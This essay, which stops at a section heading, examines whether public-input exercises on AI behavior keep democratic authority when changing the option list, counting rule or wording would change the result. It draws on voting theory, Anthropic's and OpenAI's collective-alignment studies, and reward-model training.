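# Does public input on AI behavior keep its democratic authority when a different option list would have changed the result?

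## What does it mean for a collective result to depend on the option list?

In a public-input exercise, organizers ask members of the public how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should behave. They recruit a group of people, show them some possible behaviors, and collect their answers by survey, by vote or at the end of a group deliberation. They then combine the answers into one result, which the people who train the system can use, for example as a written rule for the model to follow. AI developers and academic researchers have both begun to run these exercises. A chatbot with millions of users has to respond in some way when one of them asks whether abortion should be legal, and many people would like the public to help decide how.

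The option list, or menu, is the set of rules, statements or model responses that participants choose among, rank or rate. Organizers have to draw it up before anyone can vote, and there are usually several reasonable ways to do so. They can offer three rules or four, merge two similar ones or keep them apart, or leave out a rule that the developer would find hard to carry out. A collective result is menu-sensitive if the same people would have reached a different one with another, equally defensible option list. The other list has to be equally defensible because replacing the options with silly ones would change any vote, so a change of that kind is uninformative.

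A robustness check tests for menu-sensitivity. Organizers can remove an option and recount the answers they already have, or they can ask people again with a different list, which takes more work. Recounting works only if participants gave enough information the first time. If someone ticked one favorite out of three, the organizers can't tell which option that person would pick if the favorite were removed.

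### Legitimacy and authority

How much a failed check matters depends on what the result is supposed to do. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out the philosopher David Estlund's distinction between two kinds of moral standing that a state can have, legitimacy and authority. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. A state has authority if its commands can create duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority gives the example of a government that enacts a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and so gives drivers a duty to keep to it.

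In a public-input exercise, the developer would owe the duty. Suppose the participants favor neutral summaries of political questions. If the result is legitimate, the developer does no wrong by adopting that rule and imposing it on users. If the result has democratic authority, the developer has a duty to train the system to follow the rule because of how the participants reached the decision, even if its staff think another rule is wiser.

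Philosophers disagree about whether legitimate authority brings a duty to obey. Most people probably think it does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. *Farewell to Political Obligation* defends the view that a state can be legitimate even if its subjects have no duty to obey its laws. On an intermediate view, subjects owe the authority only non-interference.

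Menu-sensitivity is a greater problem for authority than for legitimacy. A developer could be permitted to adopt any of several rules, so it does little to weaken a claim of legitimacy if another list would have produced another permitted rule. It is harder to explain why the developer *must* adopt one rule because the people chose it, when the same people would have chosen a different one from a slightly different list.

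### A vote that goes in a circle

Suppose 100 people rank three rules for how a chatbot should treat contested political questions. The chatbot can give a neutral summary of the main positions (N), give its own opinion (O), or refuse to discuss them (R).

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | N | O | R |
| 35 | O | R | N |
| 25 | R | N | O |

Each of these rankings makes sense. The 40 want information and would take a slanted answer over no answer. The 35 want candor and see a neutral summary as evasive, so they rank it below an open refusal. The 25 would like chatbots to stay out of politics, but they would accept a neutral summary over an opinion.

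When the rules are compared two at a time, N beats O by 65 to 35, because the 25 join the 40, and O beats R by 75 to 25. But R beats N by 60 to 40, so every option loses to another. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. An option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority votes is called a *Condorcet winner* after him, and this example has none.

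The organizers might hold the votes in sequence, as parliaments often do with rival versions of a bill, pairing the winner of the first vote with the remaining option in the second.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| N beats O | R beats N | R |
| O beats R | N beats O | N |
| R beats N | O beats R | O |

The rule left out of the first vote wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the outcome without anyone lying or changing their mind. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) makes the general point that, within a cycle, the outcome depends only on the number of votes and their order.

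It seems better to score each person's whole ranking, and the best-known way to do this is the Borda count. With three options, each person's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. O gets 110 points (40 from the first group and 70 from the second), N gets 105 and R gets 85. O wins, so by this method the chatbot should give its opinion.

Now suppose the developer decides that it cannot sell a chatbot that refuses to talk about politics, so the organizers remove R from the list. This changes the winner, even though R came last. With two options left, each person gives 1 point to the one they prefer, and N wins by 65 to 35.

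On the full list, the 35 people who put R between O and N each give O a two-point lead over N, for 70 points in all. The other 65 people each give N a one-point lead over O, so O wins by 5 points. Once R is removed, the 35 can each give O only a one-point lead, and N wins by 30 points.

With these 100 people, the result would depend on the option list under almost every common counting rule. Maskin (2024) observes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that almost all such rules reduce to simple majority voting when only two options remain. Because the group's preferences form a cycle, a majority prefers some other option to whichever one wins on the full list. Under these rules, that other option wins once the third is removed.

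It is less clear how often real groups produce cycles. If every possible ranking were equally likely, cycles would grow more common as people and options multiplied, and a large electorate would probably have one. But List explains in *Social Choice Theory* that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer, and people do not rank things at random. Hard evidence is scarce because elections seldom collect full rankings. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes Warren D. Smith's analysis of Romania's 2009 presidential election, which used polls that pitted the leading candidates against each other. Smith concluded that voters very probably preferred Antonescu to Basescu, Basescu to Geoana, and Geoana to Antonescu. Basescu won the runoff with 50.33% of the vote. Smith's conclusion deserves some caution because he inferred it from polls and published it only online. Nobody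 could recount the Romanian votes under a method that needs rankings, because the ballots did not record any. Organizers of a public-input exercise can avoid this problem by asking participants to rank the options.

### A changed winner without a cycle

A collective result can depend on the option list even without cycles in majority preferences. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to go a week without food. The chatbot can refuse (A), warn the user and then answer (B), or answer without a warning (C).

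| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 20 | B | C | A |

This time there is a Condorcet winner, B, which beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35. But B loses under plurality rule, the method most people would think of first. Each person votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. A gets 45 votes, C gets 35 and B gets 20, so the winning answer is that the chatbot should refuse. If C is not on the list, its 35 supporters vote for B, which then wins by 55 to 45.

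A majority of 55 also prefers C to A, so A would lose a head-to-head vote against either rival. A wins the three-way plurality vote only because the people who want some kind of answer split their votes between B and C. Borda noticed in the 18th century that plurality voting could elect such an option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* ranks this as the method's most pervasive problem.

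The same ballots produce different winners under other counting rules. A runoff eliminates B, which has the fewest first choices, and C then beats A by 55 to 45. The Borda count gives B 120 points and the others 90 each. So refusing wins under plurality, answering freely wins under a runoff, and warning first wins under the Borda count or pairwise voting. The counting rule also changed the result when a group of scientists ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft, a case that the political scientist William Riker made well known and Kurrild-Klitgaard repeats. Two of the four methods applied to their rankings picked one set of trajectories, and the other two picked another. Plurality voting would have produced a third outcome.

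In the fasting example, unlike the vote on political questions, changing the counting rule fixes the problem. Pairwise voting picks B from the full list, and B still wins if the organizers remove A or C. The same is true of the Borda count. This happens because the three options lie on a line from most cautious to most permissive, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Such rankings are called *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, pairwise majorities never form a cycle, and the middle voter's favorite beats every other option. The example has a hundred voters, an even number, but the same idea applies because the two in the middle both want B when the voters are ordered by their favorites.

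The rules for political questions can't be arranged on such a line. If they could, nobody would rank the middle rule last, but 40 people put R last, 35 put N last and 25 put O last.

### Arrow's theorem

Might some cleverer method cope with every case? The economist Kenneth Arrow took up that question in 1951. He considered methods that take in everyone's ranking of a set of options and return one collective ranking, and he asked five things of them. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, they come to this:

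- The method must handle any combination of rankings that people might submit.
- It must always return a ranking. Ties are fine, but cycles are not.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two against each other.

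The last of these is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or the independence condition for short. Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options.

In the vote on political questions, pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, since the contest between N and O depends only on how people rank those two, but it produces a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose all 100 people move R to the bottom of their lists and change nothing else. Nobody has changed their view of N and O, but O's lead of 110 to 105 in Borda scores becomes a lead of 165 to 135 for N.

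Arrow's condition concerns people who change their rankings while the list stays fixed, whereas an organizer who strikes an option changes the list. Arrow himself blurred this distinction by illustrating independence with a candidate who dies after the polls close. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, one would naturally suppose that everyone's preferences stay the same in that case. Scholars still argue over whether he mistook one condition for another. In counting votes, a change to the list can fairly easily be treated as a change in rankings. Maskin does this by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. This method produced the score of 165 to 135, which favors N over O, as the count without R did.

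The requirement can also be stated directly for option lists: if the organizers remove a losing option and change nothing else, the winner must still win. Felsenthal (2010) calls this the subset choice condition in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*. All but two of the 17 procedures he reviewed violate it.

The two exceptions, range voting and majority judgment, use grades. Under majority judgment, each participant might grade every rule from "terrible" to "excellent", and the rule with the highest median grade wins. If people give a rule the same grade whatever else is on the list, removing one rule leaves the grades of the others unchanged, which may be a good reason to collect ratings in public-input exercises. But a participant who calls a rule "acceptable" because the one next to it is dreadful might grade it lower without that comparison. And if people's thresholds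 for awarding a grade might differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for all possible rankings, but it doesn't make every vote arbitrary, since pairwise voting works well for the fasting request. Riker went much further and concluded from such results that votes reveal no popular will, while other theorists think Arrow's conditions are too demanding.

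Maskin is one of the latter. He accepts that independence usefully stops spoilers, which are losing options that take enough votes from a similar option to make a third one win. (In the plurality vote on fasting, C spoils the result for B.) But he thinks the condition also discards evidence about how strongly people feel. By his reasoning, someone who ranks a third option between two others probably sees a bigger difference between those two than someone who ranks them side by side. That applies to the 35 people who ranked refusal between the chatbot's opinion and a neutral summary. O's two-point lead on their ballots could then reflect a real strength of feeling, and removing R would discard the evidence of it. If so, the longer list gives the better-informed result, and the change in the winner doesn't count against it.

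That is a serious defense of the Borda count, but it is weaker than it seems when somebody has composed the list. Maskin assumes an observer with no advance reason to expect any option to land in one place rather than another. An organizer often has such a reason. If the organizer adds a near-copy of refusal that everyone ranks just below the original, O's lead over N grows from 5 points to 40, although nobody feels any more strongly than before.

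### Four reasons why a result changes

When a robustness check produces a different winner, the cause may be a cycle in people's collective preferences. Recounting the rankings will reveal the cycle, but no familiar counting method will remove it, because whichever option wins, a majority prefers some other option.

The counting rule may instead be at fault, as plurality is in the fasting example. Recounting the ballots under other rules reveals this too, and in this case it also suggests a replacement. But organizers have to choose the rule before they see the ballots, because comparing rules afterward amounts to choosing a winner.

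The option list may also influence how people rank the options. Both numerical examples assume that people arrive with their rankings already made, as does most of social choice theory, the field to which Arrow's theorem belongs. But many participants have probably never considered how a chatbot should handle a political question, so they form an answer when asked and rely mostly on the list. "Refuse to answer" and "decline to take sides" may describe the same behavior but attract different people. Warning and then answering looks like a moderate compromise next to "answer freely", but less so when the only other option is refusal. Organizers cannot tell from the old ballots whether the list had this effect, so they have to rerun the exercise with different wording.

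Finally, the list may have lacked an option that people wanted. Suppose that 70 of the 100 people in the fasting example would most like the chatbot to ask why the user wants to know before it does anything else (D), but nobody thought to include that option. Pairwise voting over A, B and C picks B, and B still wins if A or C is removed, so the result looks sound. If D had been on the list, it would have beaten each of the other options by at least 70 to 30, and removing any of them would not have changed its win.

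The winner changes in this case because the original list excluded an option that 70 people wanted. In the other three cases (a cycle, a badly chosen counting rule and suggestive wording), the result is unstable. The same people can give different answers to essentially the same question, so the developer has reason to doubt that the result is *the* answer. The 70 people who want D have a settled preference, which more counting would only confirm, but the original list gave them no way to express it. They can object to that exclusion even when the published result passes every recount. The two lists are not equally defensible once the organizers know what people wanted, so the change reveals a defect in the original list more than sensitivity in the public's answer.

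An added option can change the result without being evidence of exclusion. Adding refusal to a list that contains only the neutral summary (N) and the chatbot's opinion (O) switches the Borda winner from N to O, even though refusal itself comes last. A reasonable test is whether the added option beats each of the others one to one, as D does. Organizers can apply this test only if they know the option exists, so they have to ask participants what was missing from the list.

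## Do public-input exercises on AI behavior give results that depend on their design?

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic ran a public-input exercise that let participants add their own options. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which had already run public assemblies on AI, and asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge which of two responses is better. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its own model, Claude, and the company wanted to know what outsiders would write.

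### Collective Constitutional AI

For the exercise described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the organizers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements on Polis, an online platform. After casting 30 votes, they could write new statements for the others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

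The organizers wrote 21 seed statements to start the list, basing seven directly on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

That is a fair argument about the votes, but it applies less to what people wrote. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed statements unrelated to the task. The organizers added seeds because examples change what people contribute. At least one seed also made it into the final text. Huang and colleagues list "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" as a seed, and Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), includes it among three statements that the organizers merged into one principle. Since the other two also condemned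 racism or discrimination, a similar principle would probably have appeared without the seed.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the list alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not carry out. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. The reason was sensible, but the removal still took an option away from people who may have wanted it.

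To turn the votes into rules, the organizers used Polis's standard method, which sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other group that did. If 90% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.81. If everyone in one group agrees but only 60% of the other, it scores 0.60. This rule, called *group-aware consensus*, stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also leaves disputes unsettled. The public constitution includes neither a statement that put the common good above individual rights nor one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the groups.

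The organizers used the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution to decide how much of the public's list to include. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well, which put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and worried that a text of a very different length might cause problems in training.

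The option list can affect the result even when people vote on statements one at a time and don't have to give up one statement to support another. Only a limited number of statements can qualify, so a popular new statement pushes out the weakest one that would have made it. The opinion groups also depend on the votes on all the statements, so a different list could divide the same people differently.

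Suppose 86 out of 100 people agree with a statement and Polis divides the 100 into two equal groups. If support is even, the statement scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and clears the cutoff. If all 14 of the others land in one group, it scores 1.00 × 0.72, or 0.72, and just misses. Nobody has changed their vote on that statement. (The cutoff could move too, since regrouping would change the other scores.)

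The organizers also merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, contained repetition, using the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic later wrote that it was unsure about the merging, because keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. Finally, the organizers rewrote each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

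About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The overlap may mean that the public and the company agree on a lot, or it may come from the exercise's design, since a third of the seed statements came from the company's text and the organizers matched the public version to it in size. Another run with seed statements from a different source would help separate these explanations.

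The choice of constitution affected the trained model. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

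Both were research models. When Anthropic published its account in October 2023, Claude still relied on a constitution that employees had curated. The company had not promised to adopt what participants chose, so any later use of their principles in Claude would have been its own decision.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI gave participants much less control over the options in a study it published in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI was already running pilot studies by February 2025, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. In the August study, participants looked at examples rather than reviewing the Model Spec directly.

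OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, it generated three responses meant to cover different realistic opinions and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the four responses to 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Participants also scored a set of prewritten criteria and wrote some of their own. Anyone who wanted a response that wasn't among the four could say so in their explanations and criteria.

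The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same four responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds, because it depends on the responses that people had to rank. Four responses make six pairs. If one response is so bad that both the participants and the model always put it last, they will agree on the three pairs that include it. Even if they agree only half the time on the other three, as they would by chance, they will agree on 75% of pairs overall. OpenAI tried to avoid this by writing responses that realistic people might favor, so the 80% probably reflects more real agreement than this example suggests. Still, nobody can say how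 much of it would remain with four other responses.

The prompts matter too, as OpenAI acknowledges in the study's limitations: "the prompts we pre-selected for input shaped the feedback". It also warns that a different model might apply the Model Spec differently and so change the results.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into rules. In one, it used a model to find patterns in the disagreements, propose changes to the Model Spec, and test whether each change brought the model's rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers, proposed changes, and used a model to check those changes against their written explanations. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

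OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants did not have to consider, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Public input did change OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the collective alignment process with several improvements in the Model Spec update of September 12, 2025. The entries on the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 mention no such exercise. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes since the first version to public feedback, which OpenAI gathered through forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to collect democratic input. But the public's role is advisory. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and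 a broad group of staff gives final approval.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports having rerun its exercise with a different option list, but both published their data, so other researchers could partly test the effect of changing the list. They could delete Anthropic's 21 seed statements, sort the participants into groups again, and see which ideas still qualify. They could also remove one of OpenAI's four responses and check whether the favorite changes, at least for prompts that enough people ranked. Only a new run could show how people would have voted on an option they never saw.

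### Changing who counts and how questions are worded

Most of the available evidence on sensitivity to design comes from studies that changed something other than the option list. One of them concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Human annotators rate or compare a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether these ratings reflect real preferences at all.

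A search of two existing datasets found annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, some people rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions to a chatbot that replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. In 281 cases, an annotator rated two requests with equivalent meanings. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in about 71% of these cases, but by more than 30 in 17%.

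When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority judgment switched between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of the prompts. This happened because the inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. Those with above-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest.

The 18.6% figure shows that a reasonable decision about *whose* answers to count can reverse many close majorities. It does not establish that the smaller group was right. Someone who gives every request 100 will never contradict themselves, so part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the rating scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or down-weighting these annotators would produce a better model.

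That differs from menu-sensitivity, because the requests and the rating scale stayed the same. The reactor example is closer, since rewording an option changes the option list. But it shows one person giving inconsistent ratings, and individual inconsistencies can cancel out in a large group. The paper does not report how many majorities would flip if everyone saw the other wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose grading answers by how informative they are, instead of treating each as valid or invalid. They would exclude or down-weight answers from people who seem to have no opinion. A preference formed on the spot may still contain some information, so developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the question. If the rating task confused people, developers should fix the task. Developers should make full use of stable preferences, even when people disagree.

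An organizer can tell these cases apart by repeating some questions, rewording others and changing the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions would help. However, these checks would miss consistent differences in how annotators interpret a question. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every consistency test while answering different questions.

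### Deliberation by AI agents

Some researchers want to reach more people by letting AI agents deliberate on their behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested how much the setup affects the outcome. They ran 5,947 deliberations with simulated people, each represented by an AI agent. The agents divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

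The researchers randomly varied six factors and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Simulated people had more influence if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated preferences in numbers or spoke later in the discussion. The language model behind the agent also made a difference. Telling agents to rely more on logic or on personal stories had no significant effect.

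So the result depended partly on how people instructed their agents, which seems a poor reason for one person to get more of what they want than another. The researchers always offered the same four priorities for a given topic, so they did not test what would happen if, for example, they split limits on surveillance into one priority for police and another for intelligence agencies. We also can't infer from a change in one person's influence how often the group reached a substantially different decision. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their simple budget task makes changes in group outcomes hard to identify.

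They also ran an experiment in which 746 real participants each discussed a topic directly with AI agents, had an agent speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. People's preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. Some of that movement may be because people often answer the same question differently the second time. The 1.5-point difference between these two processes is better evidence that the design affected opinions, but it is small.

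An earlier stage of the project suggests that the format of the options may affect the result. Anthis and colleagues first asked agents to write policy statements in their own words, and in 1,000 deliberations the agents always agreed at the earliest possible point. The researchers wanted persistent disagreement, so they switched to budgets, where a fixed sum forces people to give up one thing for another.

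Anthropic's participants faced no such trade-off. They could agree both that a chatbot should be as helpful as possible and that it should avoid harm, without saying which matters more when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues found little polarization but note that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. OpenAI reports a similar limitation. The question format may therefore explain some of the agreement in these exercises. The comparison with the budget task is only suggestive, because Anthis and colleagues used simulated people and changed the topics as well as the format.

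### Changing who writes the candidates

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a change in the option list. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them, and can propose a group statement if it judges that the existing candidate statements omit an important position. All the agents rank the candidates, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which chooses the candidate that beats every other in pairwise comparisons (the Condorcet winner) if there is one.

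When a new candidate arrives after some agents have ranked the others, the site puts it in the middle of each earlier ranking until the agent reviews it. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, and it is hard to think of a much better default. But until the agents review the new candidate, the winner depends partly on placements that neither they nor their users chose.

The researchers compared this system with nine other ways of producing a group statement, using opinions from ten deliberations. Some methods changed who wrote the candidates, and others changed how the agents' rankings determined the winner. For each agent, an AI judge read the user's profile and decided whether the method's statement represented that user better than a baseline written by a single AI model in one attempt. The two judges were a small model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic. The table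 gives the share of clear verdicts that each method won against the baseline. Bradley–Terry is a statistical method that scores each candidate from pairwise comparisons.

| Source of the candidates | Method of choosing | OpenAI judge | Anthropic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the live site | Schulze | 62% | 93% |
| Agents on the live site | Bradley–Terry | 57% | 88% |
| One model asked for distinct policies | Bradley–Terry | 24% | 36% |
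| One model asked for distinctive minority positions | Bradley–Terry | 14% | 23% |
| Statements anchored to each agent's own opinion | Bradley–Terry | 20% | 37% |

Changing the counting method on the live site lowered the score by 5 points with either judge. Keeping Bradley–Terry but replacing the agents' candidates with policies from one model lowered it by 33 points with one judge and 52 with the other. In this comparison, the source of the options affected the score much more than the counting method did.

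These figures have several limitations. The live site's candidates accumulated over weeks, while the single model wrote its 15 at once, so the lists differed in more than authorship. A list of deliberately distinctive minority positions is also a poor test of whether the option list changes the result, because that test requires two equally defensible lists. The AI judges sometimes disagreed widely as well. When the researchers asked a single model for a specific statement, the OpenAI judge preferred it to the baseline 26% of the time, and the Anthropic judge preferred it 87% of the time.

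AI agents did the ranking and AI judges scored the results, so the comparison is weak evidence about how human participants would respond. The scores measure how well a winning statement represents people, not whether two lists led to opposite policies or to better and worse versions of the same one. Low and colleagues give good reason to expect that the option list matters, but they do not report how often another list would have changed the decision.

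They found that statements that represented many agents well tended to be vague, while those that named a responsible person, a method or a deadline lost support. An organizer who offers broad principles may therefore find agreement that would disappear if the same people had to choose among specific rules.

### How preference training passes the dependence on

Public input can affect a model through a written document, as it did in both companies' exercises, but training depends on more than the document's rules. Anthropic trained its two research models with the same set of prompts and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A rule about accessibility, for example, can have little effect if no training prompt involves accessibility. Early versions of the models also apologized for inappropriate and harmful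 remarks when a user just said "hey", because the training data contained too many examples about avoiding harm. Anthropic had to reduce the weight of those examples.

A developer can also train directly on people's choices. In standard RLHF, annotators compare responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score. The chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores. As Huang and colleagues note, many such systems build on the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores *r₁* and *r₂*, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

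1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r₁* − *r₂*)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger difference predicts a larger majority.

Training finds the scores that best fit the annotators' choices. In the simplest case, where each response has its own score, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the response with the most wins gets the highest score. Counting each response's wins against all the others is a Borda count.

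The earlier vote on political questions shows what this does to a cycle. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the 100 people's choices among a neutral summary (N), the chatbot's opinion (O) and refusal (R) gives these predictions:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| O or N | 35% | 52% |
| O or R | 75% | 58% |
| N or R | 40% | 57% |

The scores rank O first, N second and R last, as the Borda count did, which reverses two of the three majority preferences. More data from the same people would not help, because single scores cannot represent a cycle. If O scores above N and N scores above R, then O must also score above R.

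As with the Borda count, dropping refusal would make N the winner, but the developer could get the same result by showing refusal less often. Suppose annotators compare N with O 700 times. O wins if they compare refusal with each of the other two more than 600 times, and N wins if they do so fewer than 600 times. A modest change in how often refusal appears can reverse the chatbot's preferred behavior even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

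Real reward models resemble a Borda count only approximately, because they learn from many prompts at once and have to score responses that no annotator has seen. Some researchers also train models to represent a range of preferences instead of a single score. But with one score per response, a developer looking at the scores in this example will see that O is the clear winner, but not that 65 of the 100 people prefer N to O.

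## Does an unstable result express no popular will?

A developer who trained a chatbot on those scores might announce that the public wants chatbots to give their own opinions on politics. This assumes that the 100 people want something as a group and that the count shows what it is. Political theorists call what the people want as a group the *popular will*. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that votes cannot reveal such a will and that appeals to it are empty. If he was right, a developer cannot have a duty to do what the public wants, because "what the public wants" does not refer to anything.

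### Riker's argument

Riker used "populism" as a technical term for two claims: what the people want as a single body ought to be policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law. Ingham (2013) quotes this definition in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*. Riker called his own position "liberalism", which gives voting a narrower role: "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more" (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard).

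Public-input exercises are close to what Riker meant by populism. One of his examples was a proposal for a nationwide system of citizens' grand juries that would instruct members of Congress. An exercise is populist in his sense if its organizers present the result as what the public wants and expect the developer to follow it for that reason.

His case against populism runs roughly like this:

1. A vote reveals the popular will only if the result depends on what people want and not on how someone collects and counts their votes.
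2. Several counting methods have a reasonable claim to be fair, and they can pick different winners from the same preferences.
3. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and the winner then depends on which votes the organizers hold and in what order.
4. Voters can misreport their preferences to get a better result, and whoever controls the agenda can choose the options with the same aim. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this has happened.
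5. Results are therefore arbitrary, nobody can read them as statements of what the people want, and the winning side has no mandate from the people.

Riker thought that some results, but not all, reflect the voting method as much as the voters' wishes, and that we usually can't tell which ones.

Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, separates two charges in the last step, that the result is arbitrary and that it is meaningless. The result is arbitrary because the rankings don't settle the matter by themselves, and another fair method would pick something else. It isn't random, since the Borda count will pick the chatbot's opinion (O) from the same 100 rankings every time. A result is meaningless if we can't interpret it as the will of the people at all. Dowding finds two grounds for this second charge in Riker. Arrow's theorem leaves no uniquely correct way to combine rankings,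 so there may be no popular will to find. And even if everyone agreed on a method, the votes might not be sincere.

A result can be arbitrary without being meaningless. Suppose two rules tie with 45 votes each, a third gets 10, and the organizers toss a coin to choose between the leaders. That choice is arbitrary, but the developer has still learned from the vote that few people want the third rule.

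### Fair methods that disagree

The vote on political questions supports Riker's claim about counting methods. The neutral summary (N) wins under plurality rule with 40 first choices. It also wins a runoff, because refusal (R) drops out and N then beats O by 65 to 35. But O wins under the Borda count. Each of these methods gives all 100 people the same influence, so we can't choose among them by asking which treats people equally. Riker imagined an observer, Zeus, who knew everybody's true tastes but still could not predict the winner without knowing the counting method.

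The longest reply to Riker is *Democracy Defended*, in which Mackie (2003) argues that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting are not harmful or frequent enough to discredit democracy. Mackie (2009) summarizes and extends this case in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, arguing that the common counting methods tend to agree on real preferences, though they disagree in contrived examples.

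The evidence partly supports him. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes simulations by Nicholas Miller based on English general elections from 1992 to 2010. Plurality rule failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of cases. Two methods that eliminate candidates in stages elected the Condorcet winner almost every time, although the runoff in the fasting example eliminated it. Much of the disagreement between methods may therefore come from plurality rule.

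That helps a developer more than a defender of elections in general. Organizers who collect full rankings can count them by several methods and see whether the winner changes. This part of Riker's argument applies to their result only if the winner does change, and then it applies even if the methods would have agreed on some other question.

### Cycles and McKelvey's theorem

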